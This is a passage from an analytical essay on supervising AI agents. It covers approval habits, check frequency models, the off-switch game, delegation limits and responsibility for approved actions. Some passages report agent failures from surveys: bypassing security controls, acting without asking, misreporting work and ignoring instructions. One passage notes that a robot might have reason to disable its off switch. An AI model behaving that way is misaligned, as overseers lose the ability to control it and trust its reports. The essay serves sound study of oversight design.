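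Their objection is a good reason for caution, but the zeros are weaker evidence than they look. An experiment with three people in each group, like the one at MIT, can miss quite large effects. The MIT experiment's place in the table is also doubtful, because Mitchell and colleagues list ten of their 12 participants as students, though several were also officers. There is therefore even less evidence from experienced professionals than the table suggests. That evidence shows that laboratory results are a poor guide to how large complacency and automation bias will be on a particular job, but not that expertise protects people from them.

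Experience in aviation also suggests that fixed levels of automation are too simple. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on several airlines whose policies at first defined these levels rigidly. After trying the definitions in training and in service, the airlines let pilots combine features such as the autopilot and automatic throttle to suit the situation.

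### Approving, interrupting and looking away

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how far Claude Code users change their approval habits as they gain experience. Blockchain News reports these figures from the study:

| | New users | Users with about 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user automatically approves everything | About 20% | Over 40% |
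| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

The interruption rate nearly doubles with experience, but The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the change as small. That is also fair, since even experienced users interrupt only about one turn in 11.

The rise in automatic approval is not a direct measure of trust. Anthropic points out that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some users may have been changing the settings to what they had wanted all along. People who found the agent unreliable may also have left before reaching 750 sessions. Because many sessions now start in auto mode, new users may behave differently from those in the study.

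The interruption figures have a similar problem. Once a user stops approving individual actions, the agent may do more work in each turn, which leaves more to interrupt. A user may also interrupt to add a detail or because she has changed her mind. The figures don't include how many errors users caught or missed, which a researcher would need to know to find out whether experienced users supervise better.

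Habit plausibly leads users to approve requests without reading them, if only because there are so many. A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Over those 20 hours, an agent that asked for approval every two minutes would make 600 requests. Most would probably be harmless, so a user who approved them all without reading would usually face no consequences and would learn that reading them was a waste of time.

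The most serious errors may also be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate 23 kinds of failure for severity and ease of noticing. Failures rated more severe tended to be rated harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing). Those rated both severe and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done.

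These are opinions about written scenarios, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than did those who found it plausible but had not experienced it. They may have learned what to look for. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the ones nobody caught are missing from their reports.

### Which changes help

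The obvious remedy for too many requests is to ask less often. Suppose six of the 600 weekly requests contain a serious error, and the user has time to read only 60 properly. If she picks 60 at random, she will read fewer than one of the six on average. If the agent instead asks only about 60 consequential actions, and these include five of the six errors, she can read all five. She still has to recognise the errors, and the action containing the sixth goes ahead without her seeing it.

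Asking less often therefore helps only if the remaining requests cover the right actions. To study which actions people want to approve, Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor, with an average rating of 4.65 out of 5. They also trusted the agent least with that task, at 3.10.

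The agent also checked which file a student should submit as a final assignment. The designers considered this task higher-stakes than the email, but it did not produce the same drop in trust or the same demand for approval. The agent was only giving advice, and the student could check the file before submitting it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want control mainly over actions they can't undo and that other people will see.

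The email was the only task in which the agent took such an action, so the study can't separate the two features. It also measured when students wanted the agent to ask, not whether they would have caught a mistake if the agent had asked. Still, some students regretted letting the agent act without first showing them what it would do, even when they considered the task a success. Asking before such an action benefits these students whether or not it catches an error.

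When the agent is unsure whether an action is consequential, the ratings from Mittal and colleagues support asking. Participants gave unnecessary requests an average severity of 1.93 out of 5, one of the lowest ratings, whereas failure to ask was among the severe and hard-to-notice failures. But participants rated one scenario at a time, so the ratings don't capture the much greater harm done if a user gets hundreds of unnecessary requests and stops reading them.

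Users' own remedies are less reassuring. In the same survey, the most common long-term response to a failure was to change the agent's instructions, at 36% of the proposed remedies. Yet in the Reddit posts, the second most common failure, at 13%, was agents ignoring explicit instructions. The broader category that includes this failure fell from about 31% to 21% of reports between January 2025 and June 2026, so better instructions may now help more than they did. One participant took a safer approach and began checking the code changes instead of relying on the agent's summary.

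Mittal and colleagues recommend making such evidence easier to inspect. Before a consequential task, the agent could preview the whole process in a dry run. While it works, the display could group its actions by goal instead of listing them in order. Afterwards, the system could provide screenshots or a short replay. The study did not test whether these proposals help people catch more errors.

The MIT experiment offers some evidence that a clearer display helps. The passive version gave operators the same basic information as the manual one, but as a timeline. Its operators had among the lowest workloads, and they and the active group destroyed the fewest wrong targets. Mitchell and colleagues considered it the only version without a major drawback, though the small number of participants is again a problem.

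But more information did not always help. The active version used the same timeline but highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded. In busy missions, operators became so absorbed in rearranging the future schedule that they neglected what the drones were currently doing. Many kept asking to postpone a target until it was too late to get permission. Cummings and Mitchell found that operators under pressure trusted predictions for 10 to 15 minutes ahead as much as those for the next five. A long preview of an AI agent's plan could cause similar trouble if it doesn't distinguish the next action from steps that will probably change.

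The veto box in the super active version had the opposite fault. It showed the operator which target the drone would attack and when, but headquarters' cancellation of the attack was in the chat window. She had to remember that message or look for it during the countdown. Putting the cancellation in the box would have given her the one fact she needed to use her veto. Requiring her approval for that attack alone would have protected the target even if she never looked.

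## Calculating how much to delegate and how often to check

Simple models with stated assumptions can help decide how often to check, whether to require approval and how wide a range to allow. Most of the numbers below are hypothetical, so the exact results matter less than how they change with the assumptions.

### How often to check

Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gives a procedure for deciding how long a supervisor should wait between checks on a process. Sheridan assumed that the supervisor resets the controls at each check, using the best information she has. The procedure estimates the value of a check in advance by considering what she might see and what she would do in response.

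A simpler version suits an AI agent working on a long job. Suppose a check takes *c* hours of the supervisor's time. The agent makes *r* errors per hour, at random moments, and each one costs *a* hours of rework for every hour it goes unnoticed. If she checks every *T* hours, checking takes *c/T* of each hour. An error may occur anywhere between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for *T/2* hours on average and costs *aT/2*. The total cost per hour is therefore

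*c/T + raT/2*

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

*T = √(2c/ra)*

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, the agent makes one error every 10 hours, and each hour an error goes unnoticed adds an hour of rework. The best interval between checks is then √(2 × 1/12 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 1.29 hours, or about 77 minutes.

| Check every | Checking, minutes per hour | Rework, minutes per hour | Total |
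|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 0.5 | 30.5 |
| 40 minutes | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| 77 minutes | 3.90 | 3.85 | 7.75 |
| 150 minutes | 2 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 24 | 24.6 |

The supervisor needs only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the agent makes four times as many errors as she thinks, she will check half as often as she should, but her total cost will be only 25% above the minimum.

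Because of the square root, the time an agent can work alone also grows more slowly than its reliability. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors can work alone for only twice as long.

People may check more often than they need to. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, participants predicted a randomly varying signal at their own pace and tended to avoid long prediction intervals, even when the best strategy required them. Predicting a signal is a different task from supervising an agent, but a supervisor with the same reluctance who checked every 10 minutes would incur almost four times the minimum loss here.

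The formula also assumes that each check finds every error. If each check has a 50% chance of finding an error, the error lasts for 1.5*T* on average instead of 0.5*T*. The best interval falls to about 45 minutes, and the total time lost rises to about 13.4 minutes per hour.

This holds only if a second look is as likely to find the error as the first. If the supervisor missed it because the display doesn't show it, she will miss it again however often she checks. Checking more often may also lead her to read less carefully, so she could catch no more errors than before.

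The formula assumes that harm builds up gradually, which is probably the first assumption to fail. An agent that sends a password to a stranger's website does most of the damage at once. If every error immediately causes harm worth *h*, this adds *rh* to the hourly cost whatever the interval, so the formula gives the same 77 minutes whether *h* is a minute's work or a year's. If all the harm is immediate, *a* is zero and the formula's best interval is infinite, meaning that she should never check.

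That would be poor advice, because a later check could at least stop the agent from sending a second password. But it correctly shows that checking more often cannot prevent the first leak. To prevent that leak, the supervisor needs a check-in before the agent acts.

### Whether to ask before acting

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, the robot has to choose between acting, switching itself off, and proposing the action to a human and waiting. If it waits, the human can let it continue or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game describes any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a person, so it also covers ordinary requests for approval.

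Suppose an action's value to the supervisor is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, and doing nothing is worth 0. The supervisor knows the action's actual value, but the subordinate doesn't. The action is beneficial 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, and harmful 40% of the time, with an average value of −20.

- If the subordinate always acts, the expected value is 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10.
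- If it always asks and the supervisor never makes a mistake, she stops every harmful action, and the expected value is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking is therefore worth 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfect judge is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or bad. Her answer helps because it reveals whether the action is worth doing, which the subordinate doesn't know.

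Suppose she gives the wrong answer at random in a fraction *e* of cases. She then blocks that fraction of the good actions and allows the same fraction of the harmful ones, so the value of asking is 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. This equals 10, the value of acting alone, when *e* is 8/26, or about 31%. If she errs more often than that, the subordinate does better by acting alone. If each request also takes time worth 2 units, the break-even error rate falls to 6/26, or about 23%.

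Wängberg and colleagues show that the calculation needs only five quantities: the chance that the action is beneficial, the average benefit, the average harm, and the supervisor's chances of being right about a beneficial action and about a harmful one. The kind of error she makes matters too. If she never approves a harmful action, asking is worthwhile until she rejects 44% of the good ones (8/18). A supervisor who never rejects a good action can't bring the value of asking below 10, even if she approves everything.

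By this calculation, careless approval is no worse than no approval, apart from the time it takes. In practice it may be worse, because a supervisor who believes she is checking the agent may delegate more than she otherwise would.

Assuming that errors are random is also pessimistic about the value of asking. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human is more likely to be wrong when little is at stake. Suppose her chance of approving an action is 50% when it is worth 0 and rises smoothly with its value, reaching 73% at 10 and nearly 100% at 60. Across the whole range of values she is wrong about 14% of the time, and asking is worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of errors at random, asking would be worth only about 14.4.

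A subordinate that already has a good idea of an action's value gains less by asking. In the example by Mirsky and colleagues, a personal assistant might reasonably move a routine appointment without asking, but not cancel an important meeting. Suppose moving the appointment is worth between −10 and 30. The average value of moving it without asking is still 10. Asking a perfect judge raises the average only to 11.25, and if the judge makes random errors more than 10% of the time, asking no longer helps.

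Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more extreme case, an autonomous car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do and the toddler would be a terrible judge, so the toddler should not have an off switch.

The subordinate may not know how uncertain it should be, and this is probably the first assumption to fail. Suppose the true range is −40 to 60 but an agent estimates 0 to 60. It calculates that asking gains nothing, so it acts alone and gives up the 8 units that a perfect judge would have added. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

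The agent also has to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong. If she is wrong 10% of the time but the agent estimates 35%, it will act alone when it should have asked. For serious actions, it is therefore safer for the supervisor to do the calculation herself and use the result to set a fixed rule.

The game also leaves out anything the robot could learn from sources other than the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if such sources exist, the robot might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information, and only then decide whether to act.

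### How wide a range to allow

Approving each action is impractical when there are many, so supervisors often set a range and let the subordinate choose within it. Economists call this the delegation problem, and Bengt Holmström first analysed it formally in 1977. The subordinate knows more than the supervisor but wants something slightly different. The supervisor can't pay the subordinate according to what it chooses, so she can only limit its choices. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) works out the best set of choices to allow under a range of conditions, and shows that this set is a single interval when the two sides' preferences are similar enough.

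Suppose the right amount to spend on each of the boss's trips is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The assistant who books them knows the right amount for each trip and the boss doesn't, but the assistant likes comfortable hotels and always wants to spend $300 more. The boss's loss is the square of the difference, in thousands of dollars, between the right amount and what the assistant spends, so a mistake twice as large is four times as bad.

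If the boss sets no limit, the assistant overspends by $300 every time, so the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. If the boss fixes the same amount for every trip, the best choice is $500, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

With a spending limit *L*, the assistant overspends by the full 0.3 on trips that should cost less than *L* − 0.3, and spends exactly *L* on the rest. The expected loss is

*0.09(L − 0.3) + [0.3³ + (1 − L)³]/3*

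As the limit rises, this changes at the rate 0.09 − (1 − *L*)², which is zero when *L* is 0.7, so the best limit is $700.

| Rule | Expected loss | Equivalent to this mistake on every trip |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.090 | $300 |
| Always spend $500 | 0.083 | $289 |
| Spend up to $700 | 0.054 | $232 |

The limit affects every trip that should cost more than $400. Those trips should cost $700 on average, which is what the assistant now spends on them. It still overspends on the cheaper of these trips and can't spend enough on the most expensive.

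More generally, if the assistant wants to overspend by *b*, the best limit is 1 − *b*, for *b* up to 0.5. An assistant who wants to overspend by $100 should have a limit of $900, for an expected loss of 0.0087. If the assistant wants to overspend by $500, the best limit is $500. The assistant always spends all of it, so there is no decision left to delegate.

This model depends most on the boss knowing which way the assistant leans, and by how much. If the assistant leans neither way, the $700 limit causes a loss of 0.009, while full discretion would cause none. If the assistant always spends $300 too little, the limit never applies and the loss stays at 0.09. A minimum would help, but the boss would have to know that the assistant underspends to set one.

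The model is therefore most useful for an AI agent whose mistakes have a known direction, such as making larger changes than the user asked for, and much less useful for an agent that sometimes does too much and sometimes too little. The model also assumes that the subordinate cannot exceed the limit, which is reasonable for a spending cap that a bank enforces but less so for a written instruction.

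### Letting the subordinate ask for more

A fixed limit does worst on trips that really need more money. Companies usually deal with this by letting people ask for more. Salespeople, for instance, may be free to offer discounts up to a certain percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016 working paper; revised version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2020), Halac and Yared study when this arrangement is best. The subordinate may choose any amount up to a threshold or request a review. The review costs the supervisor something but reveals the right amount, which she then allows.

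Suppose each review takes time that the boss values as much as avoiding a $200 mistake, which is a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. She lowers the free limit to $200 and reviews any trip for which the assistant asks for more. The assistant asks only for the 80% of trips that should cost over $200, because reviewing any other trip would lead to a smaller budget. The expected loss, including the time spent on reviews, is about 0.035, compared with 0.054 for the fixed limit.

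She can do better by refusing to consider small increases. Holding a trip that should cost $250 to the $200 limit causes a loss of only 0.0025, far less than the 0.04 lost by reviewing it. A review is worthwhile only if the trip should cost at least $400. The table shows the best arrangement of this kind for several values of the loss from a review.

| A review costs as much as | Free limit | Review trips that should cost over | Share reviewed | Expected loss |
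|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $100 mistake | $100 | $200 | 80% | 0.009 |
| A $200 mistake | $200 | $400 | 60% | 0.029 |
| A $250 mistake | $250 | $500 | 50% | 0.042 |
| A $300 mistake | $300 | $600 | 40% | 0.054 |

In this example, review is better than the fixed limit whenever it costs less than a $300 mistake, where $300 is the amount the assistant would overspend. If the boss instead reviews every request, the break-even cost falls to that of a mistake of about $255.

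Adding reviews also lowers the amount an assistant can spend without asking, for example from $700 to about $200. A supervisor who lets the assistant ask for more but keeps the old limit gets only part of the benefit, because the assistant can still overspend on cheap trips.

The boss has to be firm to refuse small increases. An assistant whose trip should cost $350 would like a review, so she has to discourage asking, for example by allowing less than $200 if a review shows that the trip didn't qualify. But once the review is done and she knows that $350 is right, she will be tempted to allow it. If the assistant expects this, the rule will no longer discourage him from asking.

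Halac and Yared prove that reviewing only the requests above a threshold is best when reviews are cheap enough, and that reviewing every request is never best, however cheap reviews are. Reviewing large requests also keeps people honest when they make smaller ones, because nobody can get more money by pretending to have an expensive trip.

When reviews cost more, it may be better to review only medium-sized requests and let the largest through without review. This reduces the number of reviews, but the supervisor has to allow considerable overspending on the largest requests, or people with medium-sized requests will ask for more to avoid a review. She also has to stick to decisions she will later regret. Halac and Yared find that if she can't, the ordinary threshold is best whenever reviews are worth having.

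The weakest assumption is that a review always reveals the truth. This may be nearly true of a hotel bill, but a supervisor can study an AI agent's code for an hour and still miss an error. The low limits in the table also send 40% to 80% of cases to review, which is a lot for one person to read carefully.

### A 2026 model of oversight for AI agents

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to calculate how much to delegate to AI systems when review is imperfect. He presents his equations as an addition to proposals like the one by Tomašev and colleagues, which contains no formal bounds or theorems. His typical case is a software team in which one AI system writes code, another reviews it, automated tools test it, and a final gate controls what is released.

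Suppose an agent gets 55 of 100 outputs right, the target is 80, and a reviewer catches and corrects 65% of the errors in the outputs she reviews. Reviewing everything would correct 0.65 × 45 = 29.25 errors on average. The team needs 25 more correct outputs, so she has to review 25/29.25, or about 85%, of the work.

If she caught only half of the errors, reviewing all 100 outputs would bring the total to 77.5, and no review schedule could reach the target. In that case, Azevedo advises against delegating the task under the current design. The team would have to find a better agent, improve the reviews, or split the task into parts the agent can handle.

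The 85% assumes that the reviewer picks outputs without knowing which are likely to be wrong. If she could pick only the wrong ones, she would need to review 38 or 39 (25/0.65). A good way of identifying suspicious work could therefore cut her reviews by more than half, though a real system would fall between these two cases.

Azevedo also warns that correction hides how well the agent works on its own. In a software workflow that he partly reconstructed, the reviewing stage was right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after it. A supervisor who saw only the 90% figure might give that stage more authority and cut back the checks that were producing the good results. In his simulations, a policy based only on corrected results authorised 36% too much. He recommends recording success rates before and after correction, and basing authority on the rate before correction.

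This is sound advice, though one of his examples exaggerates the problem. The agent's true success rate is 80%, but his method of discounting old evidence treats missing evidence as evidence of failure, which lowers the estimate to 66.7%. Correction then raises the measured rate to 90%, so the system appears 35% more competent than the agent. Starting from the true rate, correction would raise the result to 94%, an apparent gain of only 17.5%.

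The rule for dividing work between kinds of task is harder to accept, because the share it assigns peaks at a success rate of 75% and falls for tasks the agent does more reliably. Azevedo minimises the burden of oversight while requiring the system to deliver a given amount of correct work. For a task on which the agent succeeds at rate *s*, the share of delegated work is then proportional to *s√(s(1 − s))*, up to a limit that depends on the agent's record.

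| Agent's success rate | Share of work delegated, relative to the highest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77 |
| 75% | 100 |
| 95% | 64 |
| 99% | 30 |
| 100% | 0 |

The formula makes more sense as a rough guide to where reviews are useful than as a rule for how much to delegate. Taken literally, it implies that a supervisor should delegate more of a task the agent gets right half the time than of one it gets right 95% of the time, and none of a task it never gets wrong. This is because its measure of cost, which comes from the statistics of estimating a success rate, grows without limit as that rate approaches 100%. Azevedo explains that reviews of very reliable work rarely find errors, which is a good reason to review such work less, but not to delegate less of it.

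Azevedo also calculates an "autonomy time", the expected time before quality falls below the target if nobody intervenes. It equals the margin above the target divided by how fast quality declines. In the reconstructed workflow, the highest achievable quality is 0.86 and the target is 0.75. He deducts another 0.046 because the workflow's many possible routes make it harder to oversee, which leaves a margin of 0.064. If quality falls by 0.012 per unit of time, the system can run for about 5.3 units without intervention.

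Unlike the 77-minute formula, which balances the cost of a check against the cost of errors that occur at a steady rate, the autonomy time ignores the cost of checking and applies to an agent that gradually gets worse. The autonomy time is also only an average. In Azevedo's model, quality fluctuates as it declines, so it will probably dip below the target before the 5.3 units are up. The formula for the autonomy time also overestimated the times in his simulations by about 20%, which is another reason to check earlier.

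The evidence for the whole framework is thin, as Azevedo acknowledges. He tested the equations mainly in simulations built on the same assumptions, so a close match confirms that the mathematics is consistent but can't show whether real agents behave this way. In the simulations, outputs are either right or wrong, the reviewer's skill never changes, and the agents don't adapt to the reviewer. The main experiments also don't compare his rules with strong alternatives, such as established methods for deciding which software to test.

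Mirsky and colleagues warn that guarantees proved for a model may fail when an agent misreads an instruction, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. A supervisor can still test the simpler formulas on her own records. To do so, she needs to know how often the agent makes errors before correction, how many of those errors are caught in review, and how long a review takes.

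## Do required check-ins keep the human responsible?

Organisations require approval to prevent errors, but also because they want a person to be responsible for what the automation does. An approval attaches someone's name to each decision, but whether that makes them responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

Suppose the boss promised to meet a client in Los Angeles on Monday, but her assistant booked the flight for the wrong Monday and she missed the meeting. She could be responsible in three senses:

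- She had a duty to be there. The promise was hers, and asking the assistant to book a flight did not pass it on to him.
- She is answerable for missing the meeting, which means that the client can reasonably expect an explanation from her.
- She may deserve blame. If she approved the booking without looking at the date, she probably does. If the assistant had never made such a mistake before and assured her that the date was right, she probably doesn't.

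Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, separate these senses. They say the boss is open to blame unless she can offer a justification or an excuse. A justification shows that she did nothing wrong, for example because she missed the meeting to take an injured colleague to hospital. With an excuse, she admits a failure but gives a reason not to blame her for it, such as an itinerary that showed the wrong date.

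### The argument for approval

The case for saying that a required approval keeps the supervisor responsible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A supervisor who hands over a task remains responsible for the outcome.
2. A person who is responsible for an outcome should have matching authority over it.
3. A required approval preserves the supervisor's authority, because the subordinate cannot act until she accepts.
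4. The supervisor who approves an action therefore remains responsible for it.

Miller's first requirement for delegation includes the first two premises. Eric Johnson also accepts them in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on airliner cockpits. He adds that automation has no sense of responsibility and feels no shame when it fails, and concludes that the people responsible for a mission should be able to oversee the automation and override it if necessary.

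The argument is sound for duty but hardly needed, because the first premise already gives the supervisor that duty, even if she delegates full authority. Approving a particular decision makes her more answerable for it, since she took part in it and people can ask her why she said yes.

The argument does not show that she deserves blame. The second premise is about how much authority she ought to have, and the third shows only that she can stop the action. She deserves blame for letting it go ahead only if she was also able to tell that she should stop it. If the argument starts with her duty and concludes that she is to blame, it uses "responsible" in two different senses.

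### Weapons release

As an example of a required approval, Miller's Air Force paper mentions standing rules of engagement under which a human operator must always approve weapons release. Automation can therefore have approval authority "at most" for any task that involves weapons release, so it is not enough to give the operator a chance to veto the shot.

In MIT's four-drone experiment, the version with a veto would have broken this rule and the manual version would have satisfied it. But operators using the manual version also destroyed targets that headquarters had taken off the list.

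All of those operators had a duty to avoid such strikes, and in a real war they would have had to answer for them. But the approval alone cannot settle how much blame each operator deserved. One who read the cancellation and fired anyway would have no obvious excuse, while one who was dealing with a failed drone when the message arrived, seconds before she was due to fire, would have a fairly good one.

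The rule also doesn't specify how much one approval may cover. A plan might contain one strike or twelve. If the operator approves all twelve at noon and headquarters cancels the last target at 12:30, the last strike still has her approval, but she gave it before there was a reason not to strike. To keep her responsible for each strike, the rule would have to specify how long an approval lasts or what change in circumstances cancels it.

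### Delegation as a contract about blame

Approval covers only the decisions that come back to the supervisor. For the rest, *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) describes delegation as a contract in which the supervisor tells the subordinate, in effect, "perform within the space I have delegated to you and I won't blame you". This makes delegation practical, because a subordinate who expected blame even for permitted choices that turned out badly would have good reason to ask about every choice.

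Miller accepts that a supervisor may give instructions that do harm. It helps if the subordinate notices, but he does not consider noticing to be the subordinate's responsibility. If the subordinate fails to notice, the supervisor has no reason to trust it less, though it may have reason to trust her less.

Suppose a supervisor lets a drone choose any route through a valley. It flies low over a farm and frightens a horse, which injures the farmer. Under the contract, the supervisor can't blame the drone, because her instructions didn't exclude the farm. But the farmer never agreed to the contract, so he should still get an answer, and by the first premise the supervisor owes him one. Whether she also deserves blame depends on whether she should have foreseen the danger and kept the drone away.

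The contract also has unwritten terms. A quarterback who calls a long pass doesn't have to tell his team not to shoot the other players. Miller calls this shared background of rules and priorities a "backplane", and he thinks a subordinate should question an order that conflicts with it. For example, a drone should warn the operator before it starts a play that will leave it too little fuel to get home.

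This seems to conflict with his view that subordinates needn't detect harmful instructions, unless the first concerns blame and the second concerns design. A supervisor can fault a human assistant for not knowing better. A machine has only the background rules that somebody built into it or trained it to follow, so if an obvious one is missing, the farmer has reason to question its makers too.

### Harm inside an AI agent's limits

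Baum and colleagues consider a similar case with an AI agent. The head of a research group lets an agent handle her professional correspondence, including drafting replies and declining unimportant meetings. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour, so she would lose the benefit of delegating if she approved every action. But if she reviewed only overall patterns, she might discover a problem too late.

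They therefore propose "anticipatory" oversight. Before the agent starts, the human writes down its purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should consider and when it must check in with her. Afterwards she reviews what it did and revises these instructions. The agent still needs her approval in the cases she has singled out.

Now suppose that the agent declines a student's requests for meetings, week after week, until the student has no supervision at all. Each refusal may have been within its authority. Who must answer depends on where the arrangement failed:

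| What went wrong | Who must answer | Whether blame follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: her instructions and inspections were reasonable, and nobody could have foreseen the harm | The research head | No |
| Her instructions did not separate students' requests from routine ones | The research head | Yes, unless she has an excuse |
| She did not read the records that showed the pattern | The research head | Yes, unless she has an excuse |
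| The system could not put her instructions into effect, or the agent did not follow them | The provider, and possibly the research head as well | Depends on the fault, if any |

The first row is the controversial one. Baum and colleagues call this answerability "strict" because it does not depend on fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person is not answerable for a harm if, in the situation, she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she was doing. Kiener replies that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. The research head could not have predicted which message the agent would mishandle, but she knew that an agent handling her mail might neglect a student or leak a confidential draft.

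This reply works well for someone who chose the agent, wrote its instructions and can change them, but less well for an employee who clicks "approve" in a system her managers bought and configured. She had little chance to take precautions, so by Kiener's own reasoning the managers are more clearly answerable than she is. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators may limit what a supervisor can put in her instructions.

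Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that each additional person who bears responsibility reduces everyone else's share. The research head and the provider can both owe the student a full explanation. On this view, a company can't argue that the user's approval leaves it with nothing to answer for. They point out that this does not settle who must pay compensation.

If the research head is answerable but not to blame, the student is still entitled to demand an explanation from her, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent ranked the requests as it did. This may still seem to achieve little, since she could explain that her instructions were reasonable, apologise, and change nothing. The entitlement is also only useful if the student can see the records and has somewhere to complain, and a university has to provide both.

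### Authority that exists only in principle

The third premise, that approval preserves authority, was doubtful well before AI agents. In the 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods imagines a computer consultant that collects data from its user and offers a solution. The user is responsible for the outcome and may override the computer, but in practice can only accept or reject what it offers. Woods calls this a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Some users will reject every solution, perhaps by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable, while others will accept every solution because the consequences of a mistaken override are too serious.

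Accepting every recommendation can make sense for the operator even if it is bad for everybody else. Suppose she would suffer 10 units of blame for blocking a correct strike, but only 2 for approving a wrong one that the computer had recommended. If she thinks the strike is wrong with probability *p*, she can expect 2*p* units of blame for approving it and 10(1 − *p*) for blocking it. Blocking is better for her only if *p* is above 10/12, or about 83%, so an operator who is 80% sure that the strike is wrong will protect herself by approving it.

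According to Woods, people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally pass on both the authority to deal with it and the responsibility for the result. When they consult a computer instead, the computer effectively makes the decision, but they keep the responsibility.

He also quotes an example from circuit design, in which a program lays out a circuit but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. Because the engineer doesn't know why the program put the components where it did, he must think through the whole problem from the beginning. An approver who wants to check a proposal properly may have to do the same, which uses up the time that delegating was meant to save. Checking also requires expertise, which she may lose if the machine does all the work that would give her practice.

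Eric Johnson, borrowing a phrase, writes that operators who lack the time or knowledge to verify what automation is doing may be "cognitively railroaded" into following it. In his simulations of airliners descending and approaching an airport, he also counts the extra monitoring required when a pilot is responsible for something the automation controls. A mismatch between responsibility and authority can therefore add to the pilot's workload even on a flight where nothing goes wrong.

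### Who benefits from the approval

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident involving an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over how the system behaved. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Hindsight makes it easier to blame the operator. *Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, discusses how knowing the outcome affects the way people attribute errors. After a wrong strike, investigators know which of an operator's 200 approvals to examine, but that request may have looked to her like the other 199 when she approved it.

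In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The requirement can still make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable, and it lets agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies justify using the algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on that oversight.

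Baum and colleagues see a similar danger in their own proposal. A company could write instructions for its agents and schedule regular inspections without letting either affect what the agents do. They call this "oversight theatre". Their framework makes it easier to recognise but, as they admit, doesn't prevent it.

An approver can still deserve blame, for example if she had plenty of time, clear information and no penalty for refusing, but approved a strike without reading the screen. Investigators have to find out whether an operator had that time, information and freedom to refuse, because her approval will look the same in the record either way.

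### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven distinguish meaningful human control from nominal control by two conditions. As Baum and colleagues summarise them, the first, "tracking", is that the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The second, "tracing", is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in an appropriate position to take moral responsibility for it.

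A strike meets the tracking condition only if the drone would have held its fire given a good reason to. If the operator approves everything without reading it, the drone destroys the target whether or not headquarters has cancelled the attack, so the condition fails despite the approval. A drone that received the cancellation directly and dropped the target from its plan would respond to that reason without anyone's approval.

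A system can also respond to immediate reasons and miss larger ones. In an example from Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, a self-driving car brakes and merges well but ignores the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A supervisor who approves actions one at a time can make the same mistake. In the research group, she might have approved each of the refusals that together left the student without supervision.

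The tracing condition allows the responsible person to be someone other than the approver, such as a commander or a designer who understands the system better than the operator does. This partly answers Elish, because it gives investigators a reason to look beyond the nearest human. But an organisation can still blame the operator. The two conditions also do not specify whose reasons count, and a commander, an operator and a civilian near the target may all have different ones.

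*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates meaningful human control to ability, authority, responsibility and accountability. A simple way to connect these is to require that nobody be responsible for more than she has authority over, or have authority over more than she can judge.

Different mismatches between authority and ability call for different remedies. An operator who may refuse any strike but can't tell which ones are wrong has more authority than ability, and better information or training could help. If she sees the mistake but needs a colonel's permission to refuse, she has too little authority, which a better display won't fix.

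### What the rules require

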